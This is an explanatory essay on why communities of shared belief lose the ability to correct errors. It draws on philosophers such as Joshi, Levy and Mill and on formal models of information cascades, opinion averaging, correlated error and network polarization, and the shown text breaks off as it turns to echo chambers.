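# How communities of shared belief lose the ability to correct their errors

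## What it means for a group to stop correcting its errors

Error correction in a group is the process by which members notice a mistake, point it out, are listened to and change what the group does. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and sociologists have all studied why it works well in some groups and badly in others. Much of their interest is in communities of shared belief, which are groups whose members stay together partly because most of them hold the same strong beliefs. Churches and political movements are the obvious examples, but campaign groups and schools of thought within a science can also be communities of this kind. The philosophical side of the research is called social epistemology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes it as the study of how people can best pursue the truth with the help of others, or sometimes despite them.

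A group can be wrong and still be able to correct its errors. Physicists in 1859 believed in Newtonian mechanics, which later experiments showed fails in a range of special situations. But they were free to look for such failures, and their successors found them. If questioning Newton had been enough to end a career, physicists would have held the same theory on the same evidence, but they would have lost most of their chance of learning its limits. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi uses this example in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* to explain why it matters whether people may question a theory that the evidence already supports.

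Correcting a mistake takes four steps, and a group can fail at any of them: someone notices the mistake, that person says so, the others listen, and the group acts. Suppose a village committee has run a summer fair for twenty years to raise money for the school. Its members believe the fair makes a profit, but it has lost money ever since the owner of the field raised the rent. Perhaps nobody notices, because the rent leaves one account and the takings go into another. Or a new volunteer adds up the figures but keeps the result to herself, because she assumes she has missed something and the fair was the chairwoman's idea. If she does speak, the others may discount what she says because she is new and complained about the noise last year. Or they may believe her and record the loss in the minutes, but still book the same field for next June because nobody is responsible for cancelling the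 booking.

The fair keeps losing money in all four versions, but each needs a different repair. Better bookkeeping won't help if a volunteer is afraid to speak, and speaking up won't help if the committee has decided not to trust her. A failure late in the process can also cause an earlier one. Joshi points out that stigma around Newton's theory would have kept physicists from sharing contrary findings and also discouraged them from looking for any.

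### Why people defer to each other

Few members of any group check its beliefs for themselves. They mostly defer, which means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without assessing the evidence. A person's private signal is the evidence she has independently of what others say or do, like the volunteer's sums. Insularity is the degree to which a group hears, cites and trusts mainly its own members. Where deference and insularity are both high, most members take their beliefs from a few people, who take theirs from one another.

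The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2022) that deferring to other people is mostly a sensible response to evidence. He distinguishes first-order evidence, which bears directly on a question, from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the evidence and comes mainly from other people's opinions. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates but knows that a well-informed and compassionate friend is voting Green has learned something about the Green candidate.

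His most persuasive cases are about food. Indigenous Americans cooked corn with wood ash, lime or ground seashells. The alkali releases niacin, and people who live on untreated corn develop pellagra, a disease that can end in dementia and death. Europeans took the crop home but not the cooking method, and pellagra appeared in Italy and Spain and later in the southern United States, where doctors suspected contaminated corn until the 1910s. Yet when ethnographers asked indigenous cooks why they added the ash, they often said only that it was their custom. A cook who thought for herself and left out the ash because she knew no reason for it would have made her family ill.

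A mathematical argument also supports deferring to majorities. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if the members of a group judge independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. The result depends heavily on independence. If 100 of those 101 people repeat what the first one said, their unanimous verdict is right only 60 percent of the time.

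Levy discusses information cascades, in which people find it best to follow earlier choices regardless of their private signals. He suggests that some individual stubbornness helps a group by keeping private signals available to it. He also thinks people are somewhat selective about when they defer. They ignore the majority on technical questions when experts disagree with it, and they discount speakers who have a motive to deceive. In *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, Levy (2025) rejects the charge that his view requires uncritical deference to apparent experts. He writes that novices should not trust people merely because they look like experts, but that novices also cannot responsibly assess the evidence on vaccines for themselves.

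### Joshi's reply

Joshi grants that other people's beliefs can be good evidence. If everyone around you believes that it is three o'clock, that is a good reason to believe it, and a friend's opinion about where to eat ramen is worth having. But in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, he argues that people also take on beliefs because their community rewards some views and penalises others, and that these pressures have no dependable connection with the truth. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Sharon Street. Someone who sets out for Bermuda without a compass and lets the wind take the boat should not feel confident, on reaching land, that it is Bermuda.

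A committed member might answer that her community happens to be reliable, so deferring to it is like deferring to an oracle that really does know, and her bias in its favour does no harm. Joshi first asks how she chose the oracle. If she picked it from several because she liked its temple's architecture, she was lucky at best. He also argues that a community that penalises contrary evidence is unlikely to be reliable, however clever and honest its members are.

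In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, Joshi describes a group whose members together have the evidence to correct an error but don't share it. Three engineers look after a dam that a whole district depends on, and people there dislike doubters. All three engineers know two reasons to think the dam will hold: the materials are good and the structural engineering is sound. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break. The first knows that rainfall upstream has been unusually high, the second that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. If every reason has equal weight, each engineer counts two against one and concludes, correctly given what she knows, that the dam is safe. But together they have three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold, and the dam is going to break. Nobody speaks, because each believes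 that the dam will hold anyway and that raising a worry would only lose her goodwill. They would stay silent even if their own houses stood below the dam.

An engineer who knows that her colleagues would suffer for voicing doubts, but doesn't know what evidence they have, should be less confident than the arguments she has heard would otherwise justify. Joshi compares her to someone who draws ten marbles from the top of a shaken jar of a hundred and gets eight blue and two red. She can be fairly confident that most of the marbles are blue until she learns that the red ones are heavier and tend to sink. She should then be less sure, because she can no longer treat her ten marbles as a fair sample.

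Joshi limits his argument with a test so that it does not lead to general scepticism. A belief deserves suspicion when being wrong does the believer almost no harm, when the community rewards or punishes people for their stance on it, and when it is hard to check. The corn recipe does not meet the first condition, because families who got it wrong fell ill. Beliefs about the causes of crime meet all three. On this reading, Levy and Joshi disagree less about deference itself than about which beliefs it suits, and the central doctrines of a community of shared belief will usually resemble Joshi's cases more than Levy's. One exception is a commune that farms according to its doctrine, since each harvest gives it some evidence of whether the doctrine works.

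### The case for open criticism

Joshi presents his argument as a reconstruction of one in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill observes that most people judge badly on any matter that is not self-evident, and asks why human opinion is not in a worse state. His answer is that people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. Experience is not enough by itself, because somebody has to argue about what it means. We can therefore rely on a judgement only while the means of correcting it remain available, and even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Mill also wrote that people who distrust their own judgement rely on "the world", which for each of them means "his party, his sect, his church, his class of society".

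In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that science owes its objectivity to an institutional practice, publishing claims so that rivals can try to refute them, rather than to the impartiality of scientists, who can be as partisan as anyone else. Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, Joshi adds in *What is the Point of Free Speech?* that criticism exposes a hidden assumption only if some of the critics do not share it. A group may therefore permit every kind of criticism and still miss its largest mistake, because all its critics share the assumption behind it.

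Joshi and Levy have recently disagreed about how much criticism a group has to answer, using scientific experts as their case. By Levy's account, Joshi held in November 2025 that laypeople can trust experts only if the experts are seen to answer objections, including poor ones, since laypeople cannot tell which ones are poor. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, replied that people who cannot recognise a poor objection cannot recognise a poor answer either, so watching the exchange would not help them. Levy thinks they can instead reason that if an objection were good, the experts would have dealt with it by now. For this to hold, the experts must address objections worth addressing, they must change their minds when an objection is good enough, and news of the change must reach the public. The first two requirements are close to the steps of listening and acting.

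Levy's reply on the poor answers seems right, but his solution has a drawback, which he admits. Dismissing a good objection to bad science may feel exactly the same as dismissing a bad objection to good science. Members of almost any community can sincerely say that their leading thinkers would have dealt with the problem if it were serious. Whether this is true depends on how the community treats objections, and finding out requires looking at its behaviour over time.

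### Signs of deterioration

Changes in how a group handles evidence can show that it has become worse at correcting its errors. Disagreeing with outsiders does not show this, and neither does leaving some critics unanswered.

One sign that a group has stopped correcting its errors is that it responds more slowly to contrary evidence. A group with good grounds for its view should barely change it when a weak study contradicts it, so the useful comparison is with the same group at an earlier date, or with outsiders who have seen the same evidence. For example, a committee that once dropped a stall after one bad summer but now keeps a whole fair going after six has become slower to respond.

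Another sign is confidence that rises without new evidence. It is easy to misread because talking can justify greater confidence. Suppose two people start at even odds on a claim, and each comes to think it 70 percent likely based on separate evidence. Each now has odds of 7 to 3. When they compare notes, they can multiply their odds to get 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. But if both reached 70 percent by reading the same article, they should still be at 70 percent after the conversation. To use this sign, an observer has to find out where the members' opinions came from.

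Critics may also leave or fall silent. People leave groups for many reasons, and some critics go quiet because someone has persuaded them. It is more worrying when doubters leave at a higher rate than believers, or when those who stay stop mentioning the doubts they still have. Silence is the hardest of these changes to measure because it looks the same as agreement in the minutes of a meeting.

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. A group that shows all of them together is probably losing its ability to find out when it is wrong, even if its beliefs happen to be true.

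### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The example of the three engineers is a very small model. A model shows what follows from its stated assumptions, in this case that a group can reach the wrong conclusion even when every member reasons well. It cannot show that real engineers behave this way, or how often. Larger computer models have the same limitation, and their results can depend on details that the modeller chose for convenience.

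In an experiment, the researcher usually knows the right answer, decides who hears what, and changes one thing at a time, which makes it possible to identify causes. But the participants are often strangers who spend an hour on a question none of them cares about. They have no friendships or careers that depend on the answer, and according to Joshi, much of the trouble starts with such stakes.

Published records such as citations and membership figures cover real communities over decades. They show what people did and wrote, but very little of what they privately thought. They also tend to fit more than one explanation. For example, scientists who keep citing a refuted finding may distrust the refutation, or may never have seen it.

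Case histories are the best evidence of who knew what and why they kept quiet, but they are a selective sample. Joshi cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, where Soviet officials had reasons not to raise the alarm about radiation or substandard materials, and the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba in 1961. People studied these events closely because they ended badly. Nobody opens an inquiry into what engineers kept to themselves about a dam that held. Mill's historical evidence has a similar gap. Joshi quotes his remark that history "teems with instances of truth put down by persecution", but Mill could count only the truths that later generations recovered, and hardly anyone records the silenced opinions that were false.

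## Models of copying: how reasonable deference can stop a group from learning

Joshi's three engineers had the evidence to save their district but kept quiet, partly because people there disliked doubters. A group can also go wrong without such pressure, even if its members watch one another closely and reason perfectly. Two papers published within months of each other in 1992 showed how.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates the problem with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A hundred people choose between them, one after another. Everyone starts out thinking there is a 51 percent chance that A is the better one. Each person also has a private signal about which is better, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can work out what the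 first one's signal was. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the 51 percent and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up at A, although anyone who could see all the signals would be practically certain that B is better.

The second diner makes no mistake, since A is the better bet given what she knows. But if she had gone to B anyway, the third diner would have had two signals for B against one for A, and everybody after that would have gone to B. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the people behind her a "herd externality".

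If these diners arrived in random order, though, the person with the odd signal would come first only one time in a hundred. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents a similar model that can be used to calculate how often a group should expect to go wrong.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

Suppose the farmers in a valley decide one at a time whether to switch to a new seed. The new seed is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has tried it on a small private plot, and these trials are right 70 percent of the time. Farmers can see what their neighbours have planted but not the results of their neighbours' trials. Nobody gains by matching the others, and a farmer whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin.

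Ann goes first and follows her trial. Bob can infer her result from her field. If his own trial agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and he tosses the coin. This gives four possibilities:

| Ann's trial | Bob's trial | Chance | What Carol sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.49 | Two correct choices |
| Right | Wrong | 0.21 | Two correct choices or a split, depending on the coin |
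| Wrong | Right | 0.21 | Two wrong choices or a split, depending on the coin |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.09 | Two wrong choices |

So Carol sees two correct choices 59.5 percent of the time (0.49 plus half of 0.21), two wrong ones 19.5 percent of the time, and a split the remaining 21 percent.

Suppose that Ann and Bob have both planted the new seed but Carol's trial went badly. Ann's trial must have gone well. Bob's probably did too, although he may have had a bad result and tossed a coin. Ann and Bob would both plant the new seed 59.5 percent of the time if it is better and 19.5 percent if it is worse, so the odds in its favour are about 3 to 1. Carol's bad result cuts them to about 1.3 to 1, which still favours the new seed, so she plants it.

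Carol is in an information cascade, because she would have planted the new seed whatever her trial showed. Dan, who comes fourth, knows this, so he learns nothing from her field that he couldn't already infer from Ann's and Bob's. He copies them too, and so does everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had made different choices, those choices would have cancelled out, leaving Carol in Ann's position and Dan in Bob's.

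A split therefore just restarts the process, and the eventual chance of a correct cascade is 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 75 percent. The valley settles on the worse seed the other 25 percent of the time. For trials with any accuracy p, the same steps give:

chance of settling on the wrong answer = 1 − p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

The chance that a cascade has begun is 79 percent by Carol's turn and 96 percent by the fifth farmer's.

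A farmer who ignored her neighbours would be right 70 percent of the time, so copying helps her a little. But the farmers in the valley have far more information than they use. If they compared trial results and went with the majority, three of them would be right 78 percent of the time, which is better than a cascade of any length. Eleven would be right 92 percent of the time, and 101 would be right more than 99.99 percent of the time. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), calculates that people who see only each other's actions always get less than half of the improvement they could have had from seeing each other's signals. When each signal is right 70 percent of the time, they get about 18 percent of it.

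The 25 percent figure depends partly on the assumption that farmers with balanced evidence flip a coin. If they always followed their own trials, two matching choices would mean two matching results, and the valley would settle on the wrong choice only about 16 percent of the time. This supports Levy's suggestion that a little stubbornness helps a group. The survey makes the same point about overconfident people, who trust their own evidence too much and so reveal it to everyone who chooses after them.

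### What ten matching choices are worth

Suppose the first ten farmers have all planted the new seed, and a newcomer counts their fields. If she understands how they decided, she will put the odds that the new seed is better at about 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Only the first two fields give her any information, because the other eight farmers would have planted the new seed whatever their own evidence suggested.

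But if she treats the ten fields as ten independent trials, she will multiply odds of 7 to 3 ten times and get about 4,800 to 1, or a probability of 99.98 percent. An eleventh field would make her even more confident, although it should not.

The farmers in the 1992 model don't make this mistake, because they all know exactly who could see what and discount for it perfectly. Real people rarely have that knowledge (laboratory subjects depart from the model in several ways), and someone who hears the same opinion from ten members of a community usually cannot tell how many of them worked it out for themselves. A deference cascade occurs when people defer to others who were themselves deferring and mistake the resulting agreement for independent support. Unlike an information cascade, it involves double counting.

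### What breaks a cascade

The most direct way to prevent a cascade is to let people see each other's reasons. If every farmer pinned her trial results to a board, each new result would add to what they all knew, even if she went along with the majority, and the farmers would almost certainly find the better seed eventually. The survey mentions research which found that patients on transplant waiting lists turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them did. The next patient in line can see that a kidney was refused but may not know why.

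Talking is not enough to prevent a cascade if people share only their conclusions. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* describes a version in which people privately draw marbles from a bag and then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. The announcements can cascade just as the fields do. Members of a community who regularly tell each other what they believe, but seldom why, are in much the same position.

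It usually helps if people can express degrees of confidence. When someone can choose any point on a scale, and a small change in her evidence leads to a small change in her choice, others can infer her evidence from her choice and no cascade forms. But a coarse scale can make things worse. Suppose the farmers can also plant half a field, and their losses grow with the square of their distance from the right choice. If a completely wrong choice loses 1 unit, Ann expects to lose 0.3 by following her trial but only 0.25 by planting half. She therefore plants half whatever her trial showed, everyone else does the same, and nobody ever learns anything. The survey finds that going from three options to five cuts the typical long-run error in this case from 0.5 to less than 0.2. But when signals are right only 51 percent of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

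A cascade also requires a limit on how strong private evidence can be. No trial in the valley ever gives odds stronger than 7 to 3, so once the neighbours' choices give odds of 3 to 1, no farmer's own result can outweigh them. Economists call evidence with such a limit a bounded signal. Signals are unbounded if there is always some chance, however small, that the next person has evidence strong enough to outweigh all the earlier choices. When such a person chooses differently from the others, they can infer that she had a very good reason.

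Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, showed how this distinction matters when there are two possible states of the world, everyone wants the same thing, and people see all the earlier choices. People are certain to learn the truth eventually if signals are unbounded, but may never learn it if they are bounded. (*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* points out that the emphasis on signals alone is tied to models with two states.) Smith and Sørensen also found that when people want different things, their choices can stay divided forever, and the record of past choices stops offering anyone a decisive lesson.

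According to the survey, the average wait before everyone settles on the right choice can be infinite even with unbounded signals. The result that groups eventually learn is therefore more reassuring when people with overwhelming evidence turn up often. One person who has seen all the accounts can correct a village committee that wrongly thinks its fair is profitable, but it is harder to say what the equivalent would be for a doctrine about the end of the world.

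### Why cascades are fragile

Even a small amount of new public evidence can end a cascade. Suppose a thousand farmers have planted the new seed, and then an agricultural college publishes a single trial, no more reliable than a farmer's own, in which the seed did badly. The odds in the seed's favour fall from about 3:1 to 1.3:1. One trial can shift them this much because nearly all of the thousand plantings were copies, which added no evidence. The next farmer's own result is now strong enough to determine her choice, so her neighbours can learn from her again.

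Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much repeated releases of evidence would help in a queue of 1,000 people, where each person's signal is right 75 percent of the time. With no releases, the queue ends up in the correct cascade 81 percent of the time. One release on average raises this to 86 percent, and ten raise it to 98 percent. Even the possibility that circumstances have changed can be enough to break a cascade. In one of their examples, there is a 5 percent chance that the better option has switched, and people's behaviour switches more than 9 percent of the time.

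The paper's historical examples are less convincing than its arithmetic. In one New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers using a hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947, because the hybrid yielded three times as much as the old variety. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers thought the hybrid tasted worse. The paper offers this as a possible case of a wrong cascade that reversed. But by then the growers had eaten the corn and had little need to copy anyone in judging it.

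Extra evidence can make a group less accurate if it arrives before people start to choose. Suppose Ann's trials are right 71 percent of the time, slightly more often than her neighbours', and everyone knows it. If Bob's result contradicts hers, it no longer quite cancels hers out, so he copies her instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after him copies her too. The valley's farmers are now right 71 percent of the time instead of 75. Everyone from Carol onwards would do better if Ann were slightly less reliable than her neighbours. Publishing a slightly better trial before anyone plants would cause the same loss.

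This is a problem for groups whose admired founder speaks first, unless the founder knows far more than everyone else. Some courts have arranged their voting to avoid it. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and according to the survey, US Navy courts do something similar. Banerjee shows that people who did not yet know their places in the queue might all agree to prevent the first few from seeing one another's choices. If the first eleven farmers decided this way, the twelfth could draw on eleven independent opinions.

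Cascades are fragile, so on their own they are a poor explanation for why a community keeps its beliefs through years of public criticism. Bikhchandani and his co-authors contrast them with punishment of dissenters and the desire to conform, both of which hold a group together more firmly as it grows. Double counting can have a similar effect. A newcomer who reads the ten fields correctly needs only two unfavourable public trials to turn against the new seed. A newcomer who double counts, and so thinks the odds are 4,800 to 1 in the seed's favour, needs eleven, and the number rises with every neighbour who adopts it. So a belief that began as an ordinary cascade could become very hard to change once people forgot how it started.

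### Averaging opinions over and over

Members of a community talk to the same people again and again, whereas people who queue for a restaurant choose once. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of these repeated conversations. Golub and Jackson (2007) used it in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* to study when large groups find the truth. Each person starts with an estimate of some quantity and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates they hear, which may include their own. If everyone is at least indirectly connected, the group converges on a single number, except in some special networks where opinions swap back and forth forever.

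That number is a weighted average of the first estimates, and the weights depend only on who listens to whom. When all listening is mutual and each person treats everyone she hears equally, a member's weight is the number of people she listens to, including herself, divided by the total of these counts for the whole group.

Suppose ten people are guessing how many will come to a meeting. Nine of them talk only to the tenth, Mary, so the network is a star with Mary at its centre. She listens to ten people including herself, and each of the others listens to two, which makes 28 in all. Mary's first guess therefore gets 10/28 of the final weight, or about 36 percent, and each of the others gets 2/28, or about 7 percent. If Mary first guesses 80 and all the others guess 50, the discussion goes like this:

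| Round | Mary | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 50 |
| 1 | 53 | 65 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 59 |
| 3 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Eventually | 60.7 | 60.7 |

If all ten first guesses are equally good, the best estimate is their plain average, 53. Mary reaches it after one round but moves away from it in the next, because her friends now say 65 and she treats this as nine new opinions, when half the weight in each comes from her own original 80. After the first round, the others would do best to copy Mary's new estimate and end the discussion.

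The first round of averaging is sensible if the guesses are independent, but the same rule causes errors when people apply it again to opinions that have already mixed. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, this bias makes a person's influence depend on both her accuracy and how well connected she is.

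Adding people to the star does not solve the problem. With a thousand members, the centre still has just over a third of the final weight, while an equal share would be 0.1 percent. If the first guesses are independent and equally accurate, the consensus can never be more accurate than the average of nine separate guesses, however large the star.

Golub and Jackson prove a general version of this. As a group grows, its consensus approaches the truth only if the weight of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. Counting listeners may not reveal who that member is. In one of their examples, people stand in a line and each gives most of her attention to the person in front and the rest to the person behind. If the split is 90 to 10, and the person at the front gives 90 percent of her attention to herself, her first opinion ends up with about 89 percent of the weight in a long line's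 consensus, even though only one other person listens to her directly. A religious or political hierarchy in which everyone looks mainly to the level above would behave similarly.

Their results are fairly encouraging for groups without such a structure. Even people who average this naively will come close to the truth in a large enough group, as long as small circles do not receive much more attention than they give and do not listen too narrowly. Concentrated influence can also be useful if the influential people know more. Zollman notes that in the most reliable networks, the more reliable members have more connections. Mary's weight would be exactly right if the variance of her error were a fifth of anyone else's.

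How fast a group reaches agreement does not indicate whether it is right. A group can agree immediately if everyone copies one person or if everyone gives equal weight to all members, but in a large group the second method will be far more accurate. DeGroot's model also leaves out evidence that arrives during the discussion, and networks whose members keep gathering evidence can behave quite differently.

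### Errors with a common cause

People can share a mistake without copying each other. Two doctors who have never met may both misdiagnose a patient because they learned from the same textbook. Condorcet's theorem assumes that people err independently, and even a modest amount of shared error reduces a majority's accuracy more than one might expect.

Suppose each of 101 voters is right 60 percent of the time, as before, but 17 of them take their opinion from the same newspaper column, which is no more reliable than they are. The majority is now right only about 80 percent of the time, instead of 98. With 34 such readers, it is right about 60 percent of the time, the same as if all 101 voters had copied the column. When the column is wrong, a correct majority needs 51 correct votes from the other 67 voters, who cast about 40 on average. In a very large electorate, the majority is wrong whenever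 the column is wrong if more than a sixth of the voters copy it.

For numerical estimates, a short formula gives the cost of shared error. Suppose n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average error is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance for one person. With independent errors it would be 1/n times. So the group's average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

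n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 people are equivalent to about nine independent people. With 1,000 people the figure is 9.9, and it never exceeds ten, however many people are added. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general problem and likewise found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

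The formula can overstate how accurate a group's vote will be. When 34 of the 101 voters read the same column, the average correlation between two voters is about 0.11, which by the formula would make the group equivalent to about eight independent people. A majority of nine independent voters would be right 73 percent of the time, but a majority of the 101 is right only 60 percent of the time.

On these assumptions, a group gains much more from an outsider than from another member. Adding another member like the 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 contributes less than a hundredth of an independent opinion. An outsider who is just as accurate, but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, adds a whole one, more than any number of extra members could. To get the full benefit, though, the group has to give her about a tenth of the weight in its final estimate. If it counts her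 as one voice among 101, it loses most of that benefit.

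## Models of communication and trust: how groups come to ignore outside evidence

An outsider can correct a group only if her evidence reaches its members and they believe it. Yet Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, described a situation in which a group is more reliable when its members see less of one another's results.

He used a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. People in this model have to collect evidence, and they do so only about options they are willing to try, whereas people in the models of copying start with their evidence or receive it without effort.

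### Giving up on the better option

Suppose ten doctors treat the same disease. They all know that the old drug works 50 percent of the time. The new drug works either 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the time, and they don't know which. In fact it is the better drug. Each doctor starts with a random credence, or degree of belief, that the new drug is better. In each round, the doctors whose credence is above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients. The others use the old drug, which teaches them nothing because they already know its success rate. Each doctor then looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she has links with, and updates her odds by Bayes' rule:

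new odds = old odds × (0.501 / 0.499)^(successes − failures)

This evidence is very noisy. The new drug is better, but in about 46 percent of rounds it cures fewer than half of a doctor's 1,000 patients.

Suppose all ten doctors are using the new drug, and in one round it cures only 4,900 of their 10,000 patients. A round this bad happens about once in 70. If every doctor sees all the results, each one's odds that the new drug is better fall by 55 percent, and anyone who was less than 69 percent confident in it switches back to the old drug. If all ten switch back, nobody is testing the new drug, so they will never get evidence that could change their minds.

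If the same doctors are arranged in a ring, each sees only her own results and those of two neighbours. The bad luck probably won't fall evenly around the ring, so some doctors will see fairly good results and keep using the new drug. Their later results can persuade their neighbours to try it again. In Zollman's simulations of small groups, those with more links agreed sooner, but those with fewer links were more likely to settle on the better option.

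*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other numbers and found that this "Zollman effect" occurs only in a small range of cases. With ten people each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. At that success rate, a person's trials of the better option succeed less than half the time in only about 5 percent of rounds, so there are far fewer misleading results to spread through the group.

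The advantage grows if people collect less evidence in each round and shrinks if the group is larger. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option in 99.12 percent of runs and the ring in 100 percent. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Fewer links between members help only when good evidence is scarce, and it is odd to advise people to share less evidence when they have little of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest other ways to stop a group from settling too early. Some members can keep testing the unpopular option, or the group can require a certain amount of evidence before it drops an option. Both approaches let everyone use all the results. The researchers also point to related models in which more links improve the outcome, for instance when one member tries to push the group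 towards a false view.

Some communities of shared belief may fall within the narrow range. For example, a small movement that runs three campaigns a year, and can barely tell whether its tactics work better than the alternative, has few people, small samples and nearly equal options. But its members may not treat evidence as the doctors do, who give a colleague's results the same weight as their own, however much they disagree with her. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) reports that simulated groups always reach consensus when everyone sees all the evidence and treats it all alike, whereas real groups can stay divided for decades.

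### When disagreement lowers trust

Doctors have disagreed about Lyme disease since the early 1990s. Some believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Most think patients who still have symptoms after a short course have after-effects of an earlier infection, or a different illness, and point to controlled trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Both sides treat patients and read the same articles, and both seem to want to reduce suffering. But many mainstream doctors regard their opponents as quacks, and many of those opponents think mainstream researchers serve industry's interests.

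O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, use this case to introduce a change to Zollman's model. Everybody still sees everybody's results, but people are less inclined to believe a result when it comes from someone who disagrees with them. Suppose Ian tells Jill about a result, E, which bears on the hypothesis H that a new treatment is better than the old one. Jill isn't sure that E really happened. Her new credence is a weighted average of what she would think if it did and what she would think if it didn't:

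new credence in H = P(H given E) × t + P(H given not E) × (1 − t)

This is Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. Here t is Jill's confidence that E happened, and it depends on how far apart she and Ian are:

t = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

In this formula, d is the gap between their credences, m sets how quickly distrust grows with disagreement, and P(E) is how likely Jill thought the result was before Ian reported it. If they agree exactly, t is 1 and she believes him completely. Once d × m reaches 1, t equals P(E), so his report does not change her beliefs.

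Suppose the new treatment works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and m is 2. Ian, whose credence is 0.6, tries it on ten patients and cures seven. His credence rises to 0.88. Jill's new credence depends on where she started:

| Jill's credence before | After, if she trusted Ian fully | After, with distrust | New gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
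| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The first starting point is O'Connor and Weatherall's own example. Jill has moved towards Ian's view, but he has moved further in the same direction, so the gap between them has grown and she will trust his next result less. Another seven cures out of ten would still raise her confidence just past 0.5, and she would start trying the treatment herself.

If Jill starts at 0.20, a single result from Ian would take her past 0.5 if she fully trusted him. Instead, it moves her only to 0.27. The gap between their beliefs is now more than 0.5, so she stays at 0.27 whatever he reports. She won't try the treatment herself either, because she thinks it is the worse one.

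O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 people over a wide range of settings. Half the runs ended in lasting factions, 40 percent in agreement on the truth and 10 percent in agreement on the wrong answer. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the figures depend on the settings. They also count even one permanent holdout as a faction. A more dependable result is that lasting factions form only when people come to ignore each other completely. When m, the level of distrust, is 1, they never quite do, and the group always agrees eventually, though it takes two or three times as long as it would with full trust. Above that level, more people end up stuck with the false belief as distrust increases. The outcome is usually worse still if people treat evidence from a distrusted source as a reason to believe the opposite.

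Nobody in these simulations lies. Jill judges a result only by who reported it, and nobody rejects one because of what it shows. Zollman's survey of the field describes three other models of trust that can also produce lasting division, though they make quite different assumptions about how people think. The agreement between models makes the mechanism more plausible, but work to connect them more closely with data is still under way, according to *Opinion dynamics*, a 2026 review of this kind of modelling by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues.

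Distrust can also protect a group. In 1954 the heads of the big American tobacco firms set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall discuss another model in which one member is biased in this way, and the group does better if the others can learn to discount his reports. They suggest judging a source by whether its data keep differing from most other people's, rather than by whether its beliefs differ from one's own. This would help an insular group only if "most other people" included outsiders.

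They also suggest asking a neutral party to review the evidence. In the example above, if a stranger with a credence of 0.6 reported seven cures out of ten, Jill's credence would rise from 0.27 to 0.40, although the same report from Ian would not change it. But those results would also raise the stranger's own credence to 0.88. If the stranger were honest about this, Jill would start to distrust the stranger as she does Ian, and a second report of seven cures would raise her credence only to about 0.42.

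### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Giving Jill more information won't help, because a lack of information isn't her problem. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) argues that several processes can protect a false belief, and that they call for almost completely different remedies. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a distinction of this sort that many writers on social media had missed.

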